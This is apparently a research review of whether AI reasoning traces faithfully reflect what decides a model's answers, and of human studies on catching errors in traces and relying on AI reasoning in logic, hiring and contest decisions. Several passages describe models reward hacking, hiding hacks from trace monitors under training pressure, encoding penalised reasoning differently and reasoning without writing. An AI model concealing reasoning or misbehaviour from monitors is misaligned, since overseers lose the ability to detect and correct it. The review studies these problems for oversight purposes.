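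A changed answer can mislead too, because the corrupted text may include a stated answer that the model was copying. Many corruption studies use GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems whose worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of a solution sharply lowers accuracy, which suggests that the late steps matter most. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) removed only the answer line and repeated the test on 300 problems with Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model. Corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points with the answer line but by only 4 points without it, so the model had mostly been copying that line.

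Garcia also paired correct reasoning with a wrong answer line. Models with about 7 billion parameters got almost none of these problems right. Larger models followed the wrong line less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so 30% of the time, and the 32-billion version of Qwen 2.5 about 1%. So the finding casts most doubt on studies of small models, and the leading models are probably far larger than any Garcia tested.

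It also concerns how a model reads a finished solution, which for GSM8K came with the dataset. When Garcia examined models writing their own reasoning, the models settled on the final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases, so they may well have used their steps while writing them. Garcia wants future studies to first check whether the model can answer without any trace, then note where the format states the answer, and corrupt every part of the trace instead of only the end.

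### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not an explanation of the model that wrote it. For a chain of thought to be faithful, they require that its steps be sound, that the answer depend on those steps, and that the steps include everything relevant that influenced the answer. The hint tests produced traces that fail the last condition. Barez and colleagues also describe traces in which a model calculates a triangle's longest side as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. The correct figure must have come from some computation that is missing from the trace.

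Barez and colleagues think traces can fail to report what decided an answer partly because of their structure. A language model computes along many paths at once, as Haiku did when it added 36 and 59, while a trace is a single line of text and can follow at most one of them. Yet they estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI and 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. Barez and colleagues would keep traces for communication, but want people to verify them by other means before relying on them as explanations.

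Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) agree in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that traces are incomplete, but argue that they are still valuable for catching models that plan something harmful. Models have often written such plans openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers, so the two positions are probably closer than their titles suggest.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why traces might be informative. The first is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though this habit could change. The second is that on hard enough tasks, they have to. A *transformer*, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to write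 down an intermediate result and read it back in at the first layer. The trace then serves as working memory, like paper for someone multiplying long numbers.

METR tested this by making the hints harder to use. Its researchers chose mathematics problems that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, then gave it a hint to each answer. For one problem, the hint was a note in a software log giving the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. If a model can't count the characters internally, it has to count them in its written reasoning, which will then show that it used the hint.

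The results fit the argument well. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. A second model that read the traces was nearly always right about whether the first had used a clue, even when the clue was easy and the trace didn't mention it.

METR's definition of faithfulness is lenient, however. A trace passes if it shows every major step, even if it misrepresents where the steps came from. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the trace counts as faithful even though the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. The models were unreliable even on complex clues when traces had to acknowledge the clue. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently,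 since Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The researchers worried that this prompt made the models mention clues more often, so they also tried prompts meant to make the models hide their reasoning, and the results largely held.

I would not want to settle the dispute for every purpose at once, and nor do the papers require it.

A written plan to cheat is strong evidence of cheating, but a clean trace is much weaker evidence that nothing improper influenced the answer. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that a clean trace can create a false sense of safety. A person reviewing one decision often needs to rule out an improper influence. The finance officer, for example, would want to know that the Friday date played no part in the refusal, and a trace that omits the date can't establish that.

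The argument from necessity also doesn't guarantee that anyone can use what the model writes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways reading a trace can fail. The trace may lack the information, it may contain it in a form that readers can't follow, or the reader may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. A task that forces a model to write things down prevents only the first.

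### Useful to models, hard for people

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found that the traces that help models most may be the ones people find hardest to follow. They trained four small models to answer questions about the timing of events, using four kinds of text:

- raw traces from DeepSeek-R1;
- summaries of those traces;
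- explanations of the answers, written afterwards from the traces;
- short traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts, and that were correct by construction.

Raw R1 traces produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four. The program's correct traces were among the worst for training.

Separate groups of 25 people then rated each kind of text on five examples. The raw traces scored 3.46 out of 5 for whether readers could follow each step without confusion, and the correct traces scored 4.84. Readers rated the mental effort of reading at 4.65 for the raw traces and 2.31 for the correct ones. Summaries and explanations were nearly as easy to read as the correct traces.

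Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve models and should write separate explanations for users. Wick and Thompson proposed something similar for expert systems in 1992. Both proposals have the same drawback for a reviewer, because a separate explanation can leave out the faulty step. The ratings also measure how readable the texts seemed. In one question, which the study classifies under faithfulness, raters judged only whether the reasoning fitted the facts in the passage. The ratings do not measure whether people catch more errors with such texts, but experiments with planted errors have tested this.

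### What training does to traces

Developers train reasoning models largely by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. If the score depends only on the final answer, training doesn't reward the trace for looking good. Korbak and colleagues think this is a large part of why traces are informative, and that several changes could make them less so. Developers might score the trace directly, for example for being short or polite, or raters might see the trace alongside the answer and prefer answers whose reasoning looks respectable.

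Showing traces to users could have the same effect. Korbak and colleagues note that it would let people notice and report problems, but would also give developers a reason to train traces to look safe, if only to avoid embarrassment. They don't recommend for or against it. This matters for human review because traces may reveal less when a company cares more about how they look to reviewers.

Experiments support the worry that written reasoning may not report what decided the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises several. When researchers penalised models for bad reasoning in their traces, the models kept exploiting flaws in the scoring (*reward hacking*), but their traces no longer showed it. When researchers penalised particular words, models learned to encode the same reasoning differently. The paper's own experiments on school mathematics applied no such penalties,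 yet correct answers still often came with invalid traces, more so on harder problems.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, hacking-related terms in the traces became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

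If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model by its traces would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the fall in such talk.

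Training can also make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* rewarded models directly for informative traces and reports gains across several settings, including for models whose traces had become less informative. The traces also became more faithful. The paper leaves open how well the gains would hold up under further training or in a model trying to evade its readers.

### Reasoning that is never written down

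The argument that models must write out their reasoning on hard tasks depends on how hard a task has to be before they need to, and that threshold is rising. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measures it with mathematics problems that a model must solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier solved problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

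This makes METR's experiment less reassuring. Its 21,272 runs involved clues that required steps 2025 models could not do without writing them out, such as counting the characters in a phrase. A model that can do 40 minutes of a student's work without writing out its steps may be able to use many of those clues the same way, and on easy clues the 2025 models often did not mention what they had used. METR's finding may still hold for tasks that the newest models cannot do without written steps, but there are now fewer such tasks.

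OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 2026) examined what affects a model's ability to reason without writing and its ability to control what its trace contains. Models reasoned better without writing when initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the trace. The researchers call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for how much a trace reveals, but expect traces to reveal less as models become more intelligent. Developers can hardly give up better text prediction to limit unwritten reasoning, since it is a main aim of initial training.

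AISI tested whether models can control their reasoning traces by telling them to leave out specified content. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) concludes that several of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected.

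## Experiments with planted errors in reasoning traces

Even a trace that reports everything behind an answer is of little use if the reviewer misses the mistake in it. To find out how often this happens, researchers plant errors at known places in sound traces and ask people to look for them. They then measure the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and *localisation*, which is how often people point to the right step.

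In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people assess moral arguments about photographs. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 students look for errors in reasoning presented in six formats.

### How to plant an error

Park and colleagues took 400 everyday scenarios from a collection in which annotators had labelled the behavior in each one acceptable or unacceptable. Each scenario was a photograph with a short description. For each scenario, GPT-4 wrote one clean argument for the annotators' verdict and one for the opposite verdict. The researchers checked all 800 arguments by hand.

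An invented trace of this kind, about a photograph of a bus, might run:

1. A boy is sitting in a seat marked for older passengers.
2. An older man with a walking stick is standing beside him.
3. Every other seat is taken, so the man can sit only if the boy gets up.
4. The boy is wrong to keep the seat.

A language model picked the sentences the verdict depended on most, and an automated procedure made the smallest possible change to one of them.

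| Planted error | Change to the trace | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Step 3 disappears | The reader no longer knows whether the man could sit elsewhere |
| Contradiction | Step 3 becomes "Nobody is standing, so the boy deprives no one of a seat" | It conflicts with step 2 |
| Hallucination | Step 2 adds that the man has asked the boy to move | Neither the photograph nor the description supports this |

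Lim and colleagues planted two other kinds of error in GPT-5's answers to arithmetic, logic and factual questions. In one sample problem, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. An *incorrect calculation* might be "5 + 7 = 13". An *incorrect premise* might be "Anna has 2 apples", which contradicts the problem. The researchers checked by hand that each edited trace contained exactly one planted error.

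### Missing steps are the hardest to notice

Park and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw one trace and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Participants flagged 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of hallucinations, but only 39.4% of omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of clean traces, so the rate for omissions was only about 24 percentage points higher.

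A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and a hallucination by checking the photograph. An omission gives her no text to check, so she has to realise that the argument needs another step, and she may supply it herself without noticing. For example, if she already assumes that the bus is full, she will not see that step 3 is missing.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. The deleted sentences came from sound traces, so a reader who filled the gap correctly lost nothing. Omissions do more harm when the missing step would have been false, for example because half the bus was empty. The experiment did not test omissions of this kind, and people might be better or worse at noticing them.

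Omissions matter in practice because models seem to produce them often. Park and colleagues had a language model label errors in traces that six other models had written about the same kind of scenario. In one round, omissions were the typical fault of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 36–42%. The evidence for newer models is weaker. In a later check, the AI judge found at least one error in 23% of GPT-5.2's traces, but the same judging instructions produced false alarms on 20% of clean traces, so many of the errors reported for GPT-5.2 may not be real.

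Like the human participants, the AI judge missed omissions more often than other errors. When Park and colleagues asked it the question they had asked participants, it caught 75% of contradictions and 82% of hallucinations but only 31% of omissions. Given definitions of the three error types, it caught 79% of omissions without raising more false alarms. When they told it specifically to look for missing premises, it caught 90% of omissions but also flagged half of the clean traces. A short list of error types might help human reviewers too, though no participant in this experiment received one.

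A careful reader can in principle find a gap in an argument, but not an unmentioned hint that decided the answer.

### Agreeing with the verdict

Participants flagged far fewer errors when the verdict matched the annotators' label. Nobody told them which verdicts did.

| Trace | Flagged when the verdict was right | Flagged when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
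| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

Park and colleagues also asked how far people agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system without human review. Agreement correlated with trust (0.82), and people who agreed more tended to flag fewer errors (−0.29). The researchers suggest that people who like a conclusion examine the reasoning less. The correlation alone could also mean that noticing an error makes people agree less. But the researchers assigned the verdicts at random, so the differences in the table come from the verdicts and the arguments for them, not from differences between participants.

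Disagreeing with the verdict seems mainly to have made people more willing to report an error, and there is no sign that it made them better at finding one. As the first row of the table shows, people also flagged many more clean traces when the verdict was wrong. Their ability to tell flawed traces from sound ones, measured by d′, was about 1.3 for omissions with a right verdict and 0.6 with a wrong one. For contradictions, it fell from about 1.9 to 1.5. These values are rough because each condition had about 100 people, so the 4% represents only about four of them.

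Some of those false alarms may have been reasonable. If the boy is wrong to keep his seat, even a tidy argument that he may keep it must contain a mistake, perhaps in a value it assumes. A participant who suspected such a mistake would have been counted as wrong.

### A confident tone

The experiment tested the effect of tone by having GPT-4 rewrite the traces with words such as "definitely" and "clear", or "might" and "perhaps", without changing their content. With a confident tone, the share of traces that people flagged fell from 38.3% to 31.2% when the verdict was right and from 62.3% to 52.0% when it was wrong. Agreement and trust barely changed. Detection fell most for omissions.

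If the researchers divided people evenly among the tones, each of these percentages is based on about 130 people. Chance could then explain either fall taken separately, although both go in the same direction and Park and colleagues report a significant effect overall. The percentages also seem to include clean traces. For right verdicts, the three tones average 35%, which matches the average of all four kinds of trace in the table above, while the three flawed kinds alone average 46%. Part of the fall could therefore come from fewer false alarms. People may have become worse at seeing errors or just less willing to report them, and a reviewer would miss errors in either case.

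Hedged wording did no better than the neutral original, so adding "perhaps" to a trace probably wouldn't help reviewers, though removing "definitely" might. The six models used markers of certainty in 23–36% of their outputs and hedges in only 4–9%.

### Six formats for reasoning

The format of a trace may also affect what people find in it. Lim and colleagues used different prompts to make GPT-5 answer the same questions in six formats:

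- **Standard I/O** asks for a direct answer.
- **Plain step-by-step** adds only the instruction "Let's think step by step."
- **Self-consistency** samples five solutions and takes a majority vote.
- **Plan-and-Solve** writes a plan, then carries it out.
- **Least-to-Most** splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
- **Buffer of Thoughts** adapts a template from a stock of earlier solutions.

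In the error test, each student saw one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without.

| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Right step found | Sound traces flagged | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard I/O | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
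| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

Students who answered "I cannot determine" count as having flagged the trace, but the third column includes only those who named a step.

With plain step-by-step traces, the error localisation rate was 95.5% and the false alarm rate was 7.7%. With Plan-and-Solve traces, which more students called the most helpful overall than any other format, the localisation rate was 57.1% and the false alarm rate was 19.2%. Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that help them most.

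The raw counts support only part of this. Plan-and-Solve won the vote by 13 to 11, which is too close to show a clear preference. The difference in false alarms comes from three answers, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. Students also voted Least-to-Most the best format for locating errors, and they were nearly right, since they found the right step in 19 of 21 cases with it.

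The difference in localisation is harder to dismiss as chance because it is so large. But the researchers planted Plan-and-Solve errors in only six problems, so two or three confusing edits could account for much of the difference. Some edits may have been confusing, since none of the 12 students who found the right step in a Plan-and-Solve trace correctly identified the type of error. An error in a plan can also reappear when the model carries the plan out, and a student who marked the later step would have counted as wrong.

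Detection rates ranged only from 92% to 96% across formats and were lowest for plain step-by-step traces. Students may not have needed to read the reasoning closely to do this well, because they saw the same problem six times and could compare a flawed solution with a sound one. This may also be why they flagged 25 of 26 flawed traces in the direct-answer format. That format is a poor substitute for showing people no reasoning, because students still chose from numbered steps and could compare it with the other five formats.

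Lim and colleagues recruited students from courses that the principal investigator taught. They kept only problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats, and 27 of the first 140 candidate problems qualified. This filter made the formats comparable, but it removed the harder problems, where reviewers are most likely to encounter real errors.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found that structure can help people check reasoning. They gave 125 students worked solutions to school mathematics problems, either as plain text or in one of three interactive displays. The best display drew the steps as a graph, with matching colours for each quantity and a summary of the problem. Students using it judged 85.6% of solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for plain text. However, nine of every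 ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Students also found the faulty step 85.2% of the time with the graph and 66.1% with plain text, which is more convincing evidence because they couldn't locate the error just by assuming there was one.

The two results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues changed only how the reasoning appeared on the screen, while Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so their formats also differed in length and wording. A display that puts each number beside its source in the problem makes a step easier to check, whereas a plan may just add to what the reader has to check.

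### A system that marks suspect steps

The traces in Lim and colleagues' experiment averaged fewer than four steps, and those in Zhou and colleagues' had four to seven. Reasoning models often write more than a hundred. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, describe ReasonDiag, an interactive system for finding errors in traces of that length. It works in three stages:

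1. A language model splits the trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim and lists the earlier sentences on which each one relies.
2. A fact-checking tool searches the web for evidence about factual claims. The system marks a claim as an error if the evidence refutes it, and also if sources conflict or the search finds none.
3. A language model translates each step and its premises into formal logic. Z3, a program that tests whether logical statements are consistent, then checks whether the step follows.

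For example, suppose a model is asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It writes that the launch was in 1992 and subtracts to get 33. The launch was in 1990, so the web search should show that the first step is wrong. The subtraction passes the logic check because it follows from its premise, but ReasonDiag outlines it in red because it depends on a faulty step. A reviewer can click on the final answer and follow the red lines back to the wrong launch year.

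Chen and colleagues tested the system on 13 long traces with 1,171 checkable sentences that annotators had labelled. On average, it caught 80% of the flawed sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were flawed. In a trace with ten flawed sentences, it would therefore catch eight and also flag about 18 sound ones. GPT-5 with a simple prompt would catch about seven and flag about nine sound ones.

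Nearly half of the false alarms resulted from earlier ones. In one trace, the fact-checker wrongly rejected a statement about sums of consecutive integers because it had found a similar but different claim online. The system then flagged 18 sentences in a row.

Chen and colleagues accept these false alarms because a missed error would force the reviewer to search the whole trace, while a false flag takes only a quick check to dismiss. This makes sense if reviewers keep checking the flags, but a reviewer who finds that two out of three are wrong may stop.

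In the user study, 16 people tried ReasonDiag on two traces and then answered questions about the tool. One of them, a mathematics undergraduate, worked back from the final answer of a 97-step subtraction problem to find the cause of the error. The model had written that it would borrow from the thousands column but had not reduced the digit there. Another participant, working on a baseball question, noticed that the model had given a statistic with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established.

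Participants rated ReasonDiag an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. One said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning", and another found the diagram unreadable where many lines crossed. The study had no group that read the same traces as plain text, and it reported ratings rather than how many errors people found, so it can't show that reviewers catch more of them with ReasonDiag. The students' votes for Plan-and-Solve also suggest that a popular format may not be the most effective one.

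### A flawed trace and a wrong output

A reviewer at work usually has to decide whether to accept an output, and finding an error in the reasoning doesn't settle this. Suppose the trace for the £186 expense claim had multiplied three diners by £50 and got £160. A finance officer might notice the error, but if there really were three diners, the correct limit would be £150 and refusing the claim would still be right. The original trace had correct arithmetic but the wrong number of diners, which led to a wrong refusal.

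*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests AI judges on mathematical solutions edited to separate missing reasoning from wrong answers. One edit deletes the last quarter of the reasoning but keeps the correct answer. Another replaces the correct answer with the same wrong number wherever it occurs, so the reasoning consistently supports a wrong answer. Someone looking for gaps could easily reject the first solution and accept the second.

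People in Park and colleagues' experiment often judged the output without finding fault with the trace. When a clean trace led to a wrong verdict, only 27% reported an error in the reasoning, yet average agreement with the verdict was 2.54 out of 7. They could look at the photograph and judge the verdict for themselves. If they had rejected verdicts only when they reported an error in the trace, they would have rejected 55% of the right verdicts whose traces contained a contradiction and 27% of the wrong verdicts whose traces were clean.

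The detection rates in these experiments are therefore not estimates of the share of wrong outputs that reviewers would catch. None of these studies had a clean comparison group that saw only the output, unlike some experiments on logic problems and hiring.

The detection rates may also be higher than they would be at work. Planted errors appeared in three quarters of the traces in Park and colleagues' experiment, more than 40% in Lim and colleagues', and 90% in Zhou and colleagues', and the researchers asked directly about errors in all three. An officer who approves claims all day and finds a mistake in one of every fifty has much less reason to look for errors.

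## Logic, hiring and contest decisions made with AI reasoning on screen

Other experiments included a comparison group that saw only the AI's output, which the studies of planted errors lacked. Participants solved logic problems, judged job candidates or screened contest entries with an AI's advice, and only some of them saw reasons for the advice. Those who saw reasons usually agreed with the AI more often, but their decisions were rarely better and sometimes worse.

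### Ten logic problems

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One problem asked which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. Participants had to consult an AI chatbot on every problem before answering and could question it for as long as they liked. The researchers had picked problems on which the AI was right five times out of ten, so someone who always copied it would score 5.

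The chatbot came in three versions:

- **Answer only** gave its answer and nothing else.
- **Summary** gave a short summary of its reasoning, followed by the answer.
- **Full trace** displayed the whole reasoning trace, then a button that revealed the answer.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
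| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both kinds of trace would raise scores, but neither did. The comparison between the summary and the bare answer is more reliable, because both groups used GPT-5. Their scores differed by 0.07 of a problem. With groups of this size, the true effect of the summary probably lies between a loss of about 0.4 and a gain of about 0.2 of a problem, so a large benefit is unlikely.

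People who saw full traces solved about 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only answers. This difference is very unlikely to be chance, but the trace may not have caused all of it. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model that shows everything it writes. Both models got five of the ten problems right, but the smaller model's arguments may have been more persuasive when it was wrong or more confusing when it was right, and its answers to follow-up questions may have been worse.

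Also, only the full-trace group had to click a button to see the AI's answer. Fernandes and colleagues think this makes their result conservative, since it gave people a chance to reach their own answer first. But anyone who didn't click had to work out the AI's answer from the trace, and could have missed it even when it was correct. A better test would take full traces and summaries from the same model and show each with and without the button.

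The scores also imply a minimum for how often people corrected the AI, because nobody can score above 5 without solving some of the five problems the AI got wrong. If the chatbot gave the same answers as when the researchers picked the problems, the answer-only group corrected at least 1.18 of the five wrong answers on average (24%), and the full-trace group at least 0.46 (9%). The real rates were higher if people also changed some of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. The overall scores don't show whether this happened, so full traces may have made people copy the AI more, or may have confused them.

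Participants' own accounts of using the chatbot give some evidence of copying. In the full-trace group, 35% described using it as their main source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. One wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". About a fifth of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group had worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's reasoning. Another tenth of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and some of them asked the chatbot to shorten it.

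### How well people thought they had done

After the tenth problem, participants estimated how many they had solved. The researchers had promised an extra 40 pence for an exact estimate. All three groups guessed about eight.

The full-trace group overestimated its performance the most because its members did worse than the other groups without noticing, not because they rated themselves higher. If the different model explains their lower scores, it also explains most of the extra overestimation. The summary group's overestimate was not significantly larger than the answer-only group's.

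None of the formats helped people tell which of their answers were right. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, and the researchers calculated how often a person rated a right answer higher than a wrong one. Random ratings would do so half the time. Participants did so about 59% of the time with answers only, 59% with summaries and 56% with full traces, and the differences between groups were not significant. A finance officer with ratings like these couldn't use her own doubts to decide which claims to recheck.

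Both groups that saw the reasoning reported more trust in the system than the answer-only group, and they found the chatbot considerably more interesting and exciting to use. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people took this enjoyment as a sign of how well they had done. In their analysis, enjoyment predicted overestimation after controlling for trust, but trust did not predict it after controlling for enjoyment. However, the researchers didn't vary enjoyment independently, so people may instead have enjoyed themselves more because they believed they had done well.

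The experiment also suggests that asking reviewers whether they are careful is a poor way to identify careful reviewers. Participants filled in a questionnaire on how much they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while working with the AI. Those who rated themselves higher overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18).

### A fact the AI lacked

In the logic problems, the person and the AI had the same information, but at work, reviewers often know something the system doesn't. For example, the finance officer may remember that a fourth client joined the dinner. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge after seeing an AI's reasoning.

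Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers. Candidates had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula known only to the researchers determined which candidates were worth hiring. In the formula, one extra point for education multiplied the odds of a hire by about 2.7, one for experience by 3.3 and one for personality fit by 4.5. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never received the fit ratings. The experiment went as follows:

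1. Participants studied ten past candidates, with their ratings for education and experience and whether the firm had hired them.
2. They judged 20 new candidates on the same two ratings. For each, they made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision.
3. They studied the ten past candidates again, now with personality fit included. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this information.
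4. They judged 20 more candidates with all three ratings, again deciding once before the AI's recommendation and once after it.

Participants earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but didn't learn which ones were correct. The researchers chose the formula so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the fit ratings and less accurate than people with them. Deferring to the AI was therefore a good policy in step 2 but often a mistake in step 4.

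One group saw only the recommendation, after a spinning icon and the words "AI is thinking". Another saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs that gave different reasons for the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without fit ratings | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with fit ratings | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
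| Gain in accuracy from fit ratings (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Once participants had the fit ratings, they relied on the AI less and became more accurate. But those who saw its reasoning still agreed with it about four percentage points more often than those who didn't, and their accuracy improved by two to three points less. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that seeing the reasoning leads people to make less use of knowledge that the AI lacks.

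The agreement figures are good evidence for this. The smaller gain in accuracy is weaker evidence, because it depends on each group's starting accuracy. Suppose people without reasoning went from 60% to 78% correct, and people with reasoning went from 62% to 78%. The second group would have gained two points less but finished just as accurate. This may partly explain the result, since Chen, Gao and Liang report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information.

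The reasoning on screen was a rewritten version of Gemini's raw trace. The researchers had a language model rewrite the trace, with instructions to give three reasons that supported the decision and to sound "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". The instructions for the one-paragraph version also ruled out decisions such as "difficult to decide". Chen, Gao and Liang say that raw reasoning naturally contains inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty, which might warn a reader. The rewriting probably removed many of these. The result is closer to a post-hoc explanation in the style of a trace, though it resembles the edited reasoning that many commercial products display. Raw traces might have a different effect.

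One of their samples shows how accurate reasoning can mislead a reviewer who knows more than the AI. The candidate was rated 1 for education and 3 for experience. The AI recommended rejection, correctly pointing out that the firm had turned down someone with the same experience rating and a 4 for education. But among the same ten past candidates, the firm had hired someone rated 4 for education with even less experience. Two others had identical ratings for both, and the firm had hired only one of them. Differences in personality fit could explain these decisions. If the rejected candidate the AI cited had been a poor fit, that rejection would have little bearing on a new candidate who was an excellent fit. A participant who checked the AI's claim against the record would find it correct, but would still need to consider what the AI was missing.

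The task was artificial, with a formula for the right answer, although about 60% of participants had some hiring experience. Chen, Gao and Liang say that professionals might be harder to sway because they trust their own knowledge more, or easier to sway if the AI used their field's jargon.

### Rejected contest entries

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on real screening decisions at MIT Solve, which runs contests for projects that address social problems. In its 2024 challenge on health equity, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 entries met the minimum standard for the next round. They made some decisions unaided, some with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, and the rest with both the recommendation and a written rationale.

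The researchers have published several versions of this work, and their view of the rationales has become much less favourable:

- The 2024 version was *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues. When GPT-4 failed an entry on subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgment, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. There was no such difference for objective criteria. The results were similar for 72 experts and 156 other screeners.
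- The 2025 version found that evaluators with either kind of AI advice made better decisions than unaided ones. Rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions any further.
- In the 2026 version, only recommendations *without* rationales improved decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its conclusion that rationales did not, "despite inducing higher compliance".

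The number of evaluators and entries is the same in every version, so the changes seem to reflect different analyses of one experiment. Much of the difference is in what counts as success. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of the 2024 version, called rationales "particularly effective" for subjective criteria because people followed the advice more often. But following advice is only useful if the advice is right. The 2026 version compared the evaluators' decisions with those of a panel of four experts, and by that standard, following the advice more often did not improve the decisions.

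Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article on a technology consultancy's website, gives figures from the latest version. In 54% of cases, unaided evaluators made the decision GPT-4 would have recommended. With a recommendation on screen, agreement rose to roughly 75%, whether or not there was a rationale, so most of the effect on agreement came from the recommendation. Rationales had an additional effect mainly on rejections. When GPT-4 explained why an entry should fail, evaluators became especially likely to fail it. They let through fewer entries that the experts would have rejected, but they also rejected substantially more that the experts would have kept.

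If a contest lets a weak entry through, someone in the next round has to spend time on it, but a strong entry rejected at the first stage is out of the contest. The same shift towards caution might be useful to a bank that screens transactions for fraud. An error here also means only a disagreement with four experts, and nobody yet knows which of the 48 projects would have succeeded.

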